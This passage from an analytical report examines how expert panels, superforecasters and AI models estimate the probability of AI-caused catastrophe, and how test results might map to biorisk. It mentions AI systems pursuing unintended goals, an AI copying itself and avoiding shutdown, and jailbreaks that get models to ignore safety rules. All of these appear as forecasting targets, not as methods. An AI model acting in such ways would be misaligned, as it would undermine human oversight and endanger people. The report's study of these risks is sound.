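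Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies in which weighting experts by performance improved group judgments. However, the evidence for all three methods comes mostly from questions whose answers researchers could check, and few of those concern very rare events. If an expert gives 15 unrelated events a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, and the true probability is 1 in 100, there is still an 86% chance that none of them happens and the expert looks well calibrated despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Anyone using Cooke's weights for catastrophes has to assume that skill at estimating ordinary quantities carries over to catastrophes.

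### How the aggregation rule changes the answer

Four experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median is halfway between the middle two answers, and the arithmetic mean is their sum divided by four. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the four odds together, takes the fourth root of the product and converts the result back into a probability. The second and third rows of the table show what happens if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

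| Answers | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 0.55% | 2.8% | 0.32% |
| 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 0.55% | 2.8% | 0.10% |
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 0.55% | 12.8% | 0.56% |

With a limit of 1%, the original panel's estimate is too high by the arithmetic mean and acceptable by the other two rules.

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, but it is largely determined by the highest estimate. If one expert's probability for the catastrophe is a hundred times lower than everyone else's, the mean barely changes.

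The geometric mean of odds assumes the answers are imprecise estimates of one true value, with errors as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low. It also responds consistently to new evidence. If the evidence doubles all four experts' odds, the pooled odds double too. However, a single answer of zero makes the pooled odds zero.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, so a single expert has little effect on it, whether that expert is careless, strategic, or aware of something the others do not know. None of the three rules corrects for shared information, so four experts who have read the same report count as four separate opinions.

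### The 272-expert Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, recruited them through direct invitations, participant referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. About two-thirds of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine participants worked at frontier AI companies.

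The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw histograms of the panel's answers along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

The panel assessed 24 risks, ranging from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing their own goals. For each risk in their areas of expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions and rights, such as a global collapse of democracy.

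The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies continued their existing practices without adding any protections specific to AI. In the second, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. In the first scenario, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity in that scenario.

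| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, existing practices | 95% interval for the mean | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

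Experts judged that mitigations would lower the expected severity of every risk, but they still gave all 24 at least a 5% probability of catastrophe. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The largest reductions were for risks with high initial estimates, which may mean that experts consider those risks easier to reduce, or only that those estimates had more room to fall.

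The percentages are arithmetic means, and the intervals show how precisely the study measured each mean, not how much the experts disagreed. For dangerous capabilities, 120 people claimed expertise. If all of them rated the risk, the interval implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, which is larger than the mean of 21.5%. Such a wide spread usually comes from many low answers and some very high ones, so the typical expert probably answered well below the mean.

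### What the panel's percentages include

The three main definitions of catastrophe are far from equivalent. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths equal more than $10 trillion in losses, more than 100 times the study's financial threshold of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues had originally set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that each year. The change left the scale with no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

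The threshold also covers harm that accumulates across many separate incidents. One panellist wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year with pragmatic mitigations. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, which qualifies as catastrophic even if the losses consist of millions of wrongly refused loans and jobs. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts only harm from a single incident.

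The figures also do not isolate the risk that AI adds. Another panellist asked whether harm meant everything that went wrong with AI involved, or only what would not have happened without AI. The panellist gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works badly for some patients and delays their transplants. Removing the formula might not save these patients if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance does not cover.

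Several of the 24 risks can also describe the same event. If developers race to release a model and an attacker uses it to make a biological weapon, the deaths could count under competition, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating the 18 risks as independent would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. If they overlapped completely, the chance would be 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. The panel did not estimate this combined probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that it is high.

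The selection of respondents probably pushed the estimates upwards. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey, and those worried about AI had more reason to take part. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people often specialise in a risk because it worries them. Between 34 and 163 people claimed expertise in each risk. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, though for far larger catastrophes.

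All participants, regardless of expertise, were asked to choose their three greatest concerns. Of these, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose centralization of power, which also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among concerns but twentieth for severity. The overlap near the top gives some support to the highest severity rankings, but none to the probability estimates.

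Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief and do not present them as calibrated frequencies. However, a headline on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treats the panel's beliefs as measurements by stating that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

### Errors with small probabilities

People tend to give intervals that are too narrow, and for skewed quantities this can lead to large errors. In the earlier lognormal example, a 90% interval from a tenth of the median to ten times the median put the mean at 2.7 times the median. If an expert's intervals of that width contain the truth only half the time, the distribution is much wider, and the mean is about 340 times the median. An analyst who took the interval at face value would underestimate expected harm more than a hundredfold. Hemming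 and colleagues cite evidence that the four-step question reduces overconfidence, but it does not eliminate it.

The response form can anchor experts' answers, as can background data. Experts who are unsure how to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to spread them fairly evenly, which psychologists call partition dependence. An even split puts 20% in the catastrophic box, close to the Delphi panel's highest figures. The same experts might have answered differently if the form had offered only two boxes, one for outcomes below the catastrophic threshold and one for outcomes above it. In the panel's later rounds, the form also came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but may have discouraged revision.

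Rounding matters most when experts believe the probability is far below 1%. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, an expert who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 has to enter 0 or 1%. If 100 experts hold that belief and ten of them round up, the panel's mean is 0.1%, ten times what each of them believes. Even the smallest nonzero answer, 1% over five years, equals about 0.2% a year, which is 200 times a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking for odds such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, or by asking how often the event would happen in a million comparable years.

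Experts may also give similar probabilities to events of very different sizes because they imagine the same story for both. Organisers can check for this by asking about nested events, such as an epidemic that kills more than one million people and one that kills more than 100 million. With the tail exponent of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for past epidemics, the larger event would be about 17 times less likely. An expert who judges it only half as likely implies an exponent of 0.15, a far heavier tail than the historical one. The expert may have a reason for this, such as believing that an engineered pathogen would either fail early or spread everywhere, so organisers need to ask for the reasoning. We can't tell from the Delphi panel's data whether its members made this distinction, because the top level of the scale runs from a million deaths to human extinction.

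## Catastrophe forecasts by experts, superforecasters and AI models

Forecasters can avoid a category as broad as the Delphi panel's by predicting an event of one fixed size. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked three groups to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, about 830 million people today, within a five-year period. The first group combined experts with superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The second is a standing panel, and the third consists of four AI models. Their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2050 range from 0.73% to 6%.

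### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. The organisers paid for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
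|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 10% by 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |

The AI figures, which Hadshar summarized for the institute, come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The biological figures come from far fewer experts. According to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers put these questions in separate surveys because they feared that open discussion would spread dangerous ideas, and only seven biorisk experts completed the last one. The median of seven responses is one person's answer.

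The teams did discuss a smaller catastrophe, a natural pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. They most often put its historical rate at 0.3–0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median forecast was 3.63%, and the biorisk experts' was 8.14%. Superforecasters therefore cut the historical risk to about a sixth, mostly because of modern medicine and public health. Their forecasts for the two sizes of catastrophe are reasonably consistent. Superforecasters considered the one ten times larger to be 3.6 times less likely, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.56, close to the 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated from past epidemics.

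The experts' answers on biological weapons are harder to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, yet they gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity. The second question covers a longer period, which explains some of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific routes, or that they were thinking of other routes, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

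Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument changed almost no one's forecasts. They consider this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, which could soon be checked. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

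Comments under the institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, offer more mundane reasons. Participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies and reading others' hastily written notes. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters).

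Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay participants for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted the others' answers, and those whose predictions were most accurate scored highest. High scorers tended to give lower risks. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, against 12% for all AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower figure because that fifth is only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came from predicting one another's answers, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

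### The expert panel in 2026

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, whereas the 2022 organisers had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the first forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's stated uncertainty. The experts' professions explained little of the disagreement.

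The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10% of humanity by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the figures were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

The survey also covered a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts gave this a 62% chance, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts here, whereas in 2022 experts were more pessimistic about AI catastrophes. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

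The experts' answers for the two sizes imply a much heavier tail than that of past epidemics. An event with 830 million deaths is about 17 million times larger than one with 50. If AI harms followed the same tail as epidemics, a 62% chance of the smaller event would imply about a 0.003% chance of the larger one. The experts' estimate was 2%, roughly 600 times as high. The experts may see a global catastrophe as a different kind of event, such as a loss of control, rather than a very large accident. They may also have had trouble expressing such small probabilities.

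For cybercrime, forecasters could extrapolate from past losses. Losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. If losses kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate, they would reach about $86 billion in 2031, so the median expert expected growth to slow even in the rapid scenario.

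The same two scenarios changed the catastrophe forecasts considerably. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| AI catastrophe, median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase. That is right for the two later dates, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. With rapid progress, the median expert also attributed two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. These comparisons cannot fully isolate the effect of faster progress, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as how fiercely countries compete.

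To combine the two columns into one forecast, an analyst needs the probability of each scenario. LEAP's experts instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer was 23%, which LEAP's first report misstated as the chance of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two numbers differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it does not. The expected share is then 26%.

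The organisers corrected the wording in the report. They defended the question because they can check a vote in 2030, while people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. They also noted that the report's main findings did not depend on the question. titotal accepted both points but recommended also asking directly about probability, since some respondents had probably answered that question instead by mistake, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing.

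Other critics argued that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that respondents could not choose a scenario with less. One organiser replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Respondents who interpret a scenario this differently may be assuming different levels of AI progress when they make forecasts conditional on it.

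### Four AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. According to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models search the web each week and submit probabilities with short reasons and their main sources. They can answer hundreds of questions without the fatigue that affects human panels.

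AIRO selects the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI test results into one score, and takes at most one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe as 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

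The four models' 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6% and the mean was 5.25%, so the choice between mean and median matters little here. Three of the forecasts were fairly close together, and Opus 5's was well below them.

Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Two companies built all four models, which learned from much of the same text. The models can also find LEAP's published forecasts online, so the similarity between 0.47% and the experts' 0.3% for 2030 does not independently confirm either figure.

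The models also forecast how risk varies with AI capabilities. They first predicted the top score on the index six months ahead, with a median of 176 for March 2027. Each model then assumed that the score would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast. On that assumption, their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The predicted association between capability and risk can't yet be checked, because nobody has observed such catastrophes.

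For smaller harms, AIRO uses a series of severity steps. It adds up the damage from incidents such as human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The total can reach a step through deaths, illness or economic damage. One step is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. A regulator with a limit on deaths alone cannot directly use the probabilities of reaching these steps, because losses from cyberattacks could reach a step without any deaths.

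### Differences in what the numbers measure

Thresholds usually limit risk per year, but forecasters gave probabilities for periods of very different lengths. The next table shows their median forecasts of an AI catastrophe as average yearly probabilities.

| Forecasters | Until 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
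| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| AI models, 2026 | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

The LEAP experts' forecasts imply a nearly constant risk of somewhat less than 1 in 1,000 a year. In the other three groups' forecasts, the yearly risk rises after 2030 and then falls. The AI models' forecasts differ from the LEAP experts' mainly for 2031–2050, when the models' yearly figure is about three times higher. Experts gave lower numbers in 2026 than in 2022, but the organisers recruited the two groups differently, so the drop does not show that AI experts have become less worried.

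The largest apparent conflict is with the 272-expert Delphi study, whose average probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 was 21.5%, about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3%. But the Delphi study counted much smaller events as catastrophes, starting at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If AI harms had the same tail exponent as past epidemics, an event that kills 830 million people would be about 65 times rarer than one that kills a million, which would explain nearly the whole gap. With the much heavier tail implied by LEAP's own answers, the larger event would be only about five times rarer, and most of the gap would remain unexplained.

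Damage to institutions and rights also counted. Experts had to use the highest severity level when several types of harm were possible, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*.

The studies also differ in that the Delphi study reported means, while LEAP reported medians. A few high answers can pull a mean far above the median, so the two studies' figures cannot be compared directly without the individual answers.

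LEAP's question about smaller harms allows a closer comparison. Experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, or about 15% overall. The Delphi panel's figure was higher, even though its death threshold was a million and LEAP's was 50. Both definitions included losses of $100 billion, but the Delphi study also counted losses that built up over many incidents. Part of the remaining gap probably reflects a difference in beliefs between the two groups of participants.

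The response format can matter more than any of this. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a hundredth of that effect would be larger than the difference between superforecasters and AI experts in 2022.

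### What the groups disagree about

The institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023 to find out why people who had read the same arguments still disagreed. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as extinction, by 2100. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

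The sceptics and the worried participants could each summarize the other group's arguments well, so misunderstanding did not explain the gap between them. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

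The worried group and the sceptics differed greatly over what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, including large falls in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how quickly AI will have these effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that economic forecasters also disagreed more about the effects of capable AI than about how soon it would arrive.

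The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, and they expected people to notice dangerous systems, regulate them and keep them away from critical infrastructure. Some LEAP forecasters also thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. Sceptics in the 2022 tournament added that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places. This argument is weaker against a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, because an AI system would not need to reach remote communities to cause one.

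The worried group reasoned from a different precedent: the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. They thought past rates of catastrophe were of little use for estimating the risk from a technology that might improve itself and act faster than institutions can respond. They also expected competition to push companies and governments to hand control to AI systems because these would be more efficient. In LEAP's ninth survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would increase the risk by leaving less time to adapt.

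Sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the worried group was more willing to rely on them. One reader of the study suggested that this difference follows from the positions themselves, because people who expect the future to resemble the past can cite the historical record, while anyone predicting a break from it has to explain how the break would happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was unrelated to their views on long-term risk, so past accuracy cannot yet settle the disagreement.

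Some opinions have changed since then. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters in LEAP's first survey most often expected AI to be the "technology of the decade", but by the eighth survey they most often expected it to be the "technology of the century". Someone can believe that AI will be very important and still think it is unlikely to kill 10% of humanity.

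The 2023 participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best candidates was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said that a real demonstration would change their estimates more than further theory, while its absence after years of progress would reassure the worried group. Even so, the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups on average.

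## Forecasts of harm conditional on AI test results

Regulators could connect tests with risk by using questions like the one about a self-copying AI system that the worried participants and sceptics considered in 2023. For example, experts could estimate in advance how likely a human-caused epidemic would be if an AI model passed a certain virology test. If a model then passed, the regulator could compare that estimate with a limit without convening a new panel. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, found only a few attempts to turn test results into risk estimates in this or any other way.

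Statisticians write a conditional forecast as P(H|T), the probability of a harm H given a test result T. The following formula relates it to the unconditional forecast, P(H):

P(H) = P(H|T) P(T) + P(H|not T) P(not T)

The unconditional forecast is an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each test result is, so it lies between them. A forecaster who gives an epidemic a 1% chance overall and a 3% chance if a model passes must give it less than 1% if no model passes.

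The formula also shows that the gap between P(H) and P(H|T) depends partly on how likely the forecaster thinks a pass is. If a forecaster is already 95% sure that a model will pass, learning that it passed can raise the estimate of harm by at most about a twentieth of its value, however dangerous the capability is.

### The 2025 survey on human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarizes the largest survey of this kind, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. TIME reported that they answered between December 2024 and February 2025. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it under 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI models had reached a certain capability by early 2026.

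| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The baseline corresponds to one such epidemic about every 330 years, and 1.5% to one every 67 years. Some of the other capabilities raised the risk by a similar amount. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. The hypothetical rule at the start of this report would permit an added risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the increase of 1.2 percentage points is 1,200 times that. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase also means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

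For the last row, experts assumed that developers would keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove their safeguards. Developers would also defend the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids to screen customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. TIME noted in July 2025 that no law required these companies to do so.

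The measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase. But DNA screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the remaining 0.1 percentage points may understate what AI would still add. If the same measures cut the risk without AI from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 percentage points.

### Checking the answers against each other

By this formula, someone who gave both 0.3% and 1.5% must, to be consistent, have put the chance of AI matching the top team by early 2026 at no more than 20%. At 20%, that scenario would contribute 0.2 × 1.5%, or the whole 0.3% baseline, leaving no risk if AI fell short. At 10%, the risk if AI fell short would be (0.3% − 0.15%) / 0.9, or about 0.17%.

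The two forecasts are therefore consistent only if the forecaster thought a match by early 2026 was unlikely. Most respondents probably thought so, because they did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. This check is approximate because the median baseline and the median conditional forecast may come from different experts.

A more troubling result is that the median forecast was lower for an AI that enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus (1.25%) than for one that only answered written questions well (1.5%), even though the first would bring an attacker much closer to an epidemic.

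Suppose that any AI with the practical ability would also match the top team on the written test, and that an AI that matched the team would have a 50% chance of having the practical ability. For the risk to average 1.5% when AI matched the team, it would have to be 1.75% if the AI could not help that many novices, which is higher than the 1.25% if it could.

With only 46 experts, the difference between 1.25% and 1.5% could easily be noise. Still, it is odd that the forecasts were so similar for two such different capabilities. Respondents may have treated each capability as a general sign that AI had become dangerous, without working out how much it would help an attacker.

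### Who answered, and how much they disagreed

The institute recruited 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 only in biosecurity, and 8 only in laboratory biology. According to the forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the 46 were about 3% of the roughly 1,500 people invited. The organisers had told invitees to expect 5 to 15 hours of work.

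The post concludes that the results deserve little weight, because experts who worry about engineered pandemics were probably more willing to complete such a long survey. The superforecasters, whom the institute invited for their accuracy in geopolitical tournaments, gave similar answers, which is a partial check on this bias. But most generalists have to rely on biologists' published views, so the two groups' answers are not fully independent.

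The institute's next survey on the subject shows the disagreement among forecasters more clearly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about almost the same event in 2028, except that $1 trillion in damage also counted. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

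A fivefold increase is small compared with that range. Suppose the yearly limit is 0.1%. A forecaster at the lower quartile could multiply their estimate by five and still be well below the limit, while one at the upper quartile would be at ten times the limit before any test. The test result would not change whether the risk was acceptable under either forecaster's estimate.

### The test and the early result

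The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, lists 279 questions, of which 172 require interpreting an image. Human experts correctly answered 21.1% of the 107 text-only questions. A high score shows that a model knows things virologists usually learn through practice, but the test doesn't involve carrying out experiments.

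The survey's threshold was the performance of a strong human team. To measure this, the organisers ran a separate study with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, and compared AI models with the best of five teams of virologists. SecureBio was already testing AI models on these questions, TIME reported, but the forecasters did not know this. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team. The median respondent had expected this to happen after 2030. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

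Such errors are common in forecasts of AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that leading forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) by the end of the year, but it had solved one by November.

Leading models now score far above expert virologists on the test. This makes the 1.5% figure less useful, because it applies equally to a model that barely matches the best team and to one that far surpasses it. To tell whether a 2026 model was more dangerous than o3, a regulator would need a harder test and new forecasts.

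### Did the risk estimate rise?

A TIME headline in July 2025 said that AI available at the time could make pandemics five times more likely. If the respondents had answered coherently and learned nothing else, they should have raised their estimates that much, to 1.5%, once o3 matched the team. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen.

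Parry and colleagues' survey, conducted after o3's result, offers indirect evidence on whether estimates rose as forecast. Its broader definition of harm should have raised the estimates slightly, but the median was 0.3%. The participants were different people, and some may not have known about o3, so this does not prove that anyone failed to follow their own forecast. Still, the median is hard to reconcile with a general shift to 1.5% among people who follow the subject.

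One possible reason is that o3 reached the bar in a way respondents had not imagined. To see how much this could matter, suppose a respondent thinks there is an 8% chance that AI will be able to guide novices through the laboratory work by early 2026. The yearly risk of an epidemic is 2% if it can and 0.15% if it can't. The respondent thinks an AI with this ability would have a 90% chance of matching the top team on the written test, and an AI without it a 3% chance.

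By Bayes' theorem, matching the team raises the probability that AI can guide novices from 8% to 72%. The risk of an epidemic rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, both equal to the survey's medians. If the respondent was wrong about the test, and an AI that can't guide novices has a 30% chance of matching the team, a match raises that probability to only 21% and the risk of an epidemic to 0.5%.

When a model passes the test years earlier than the respondents predicted, they may have underestimated AI's capabilities or overestimated how hard the test is for AI. For o3, there is some evidence for the second explanation, since a laboratory trial in mid-2025 found no significant benefit to novices from using AI models. Later models may be more helpful.

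The organisers partly anticipated this problem by including scenarios about what people could do with AI's help, such as making influenza virus. A model is less likely to meet these conditions without being useful to an attacker. But checking them takes a long trial with human participants, whereas a written test takes hours.

During elicitation, Murray and colleagues ask experts to infer what else a model could probably do if it solved every task up to a given difficulty. They consider it infeasible to map test scores directly to risk because the link between capabilities and harm is too complex. Superforecasters then question the experts' reasoning. This makes the assumptions explicit, but experts can still be wrong about what a test result implies.

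### Cause and evidence

A test result can also predict harm without causing much of it. Alexander illustrates this with elections. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of the economy after its victory does not reveal what its policies would do. Similarly, a pass on a virology test may be a sign that AI is progressing quickly in general, and fast progress may bring other dangers. Consider a forecaster who gives these yearly risks of an epidemic:

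| | AI passes the test | AI does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Slow AI progress | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The forecaster gives fast progress a 10% chance, and gives AI a 90% chance of passing the test if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow. The risk of harm is then 1.5% if AI passes and 0.2% if it does not, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. But at either speed of progress, passing adds only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Most of the difference exists because fast progress is much more likely if AI passes.

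Health officials deciding how many vaccines or masks to stockpile can use the 1.5% as it stands, since they need to know the total risk. A regulator deciding whether to hold back one model needs to know how much risk that model causes, and the 1.5% would greatly exaggerate this. Respondents to the 2025 survey may have been especially prone to mixing the total risk with the risk caused by one model. Someone who expected AI to match the top team after 2030 had to imagine AI advancing much faster than expected to consider a match in early 2026.

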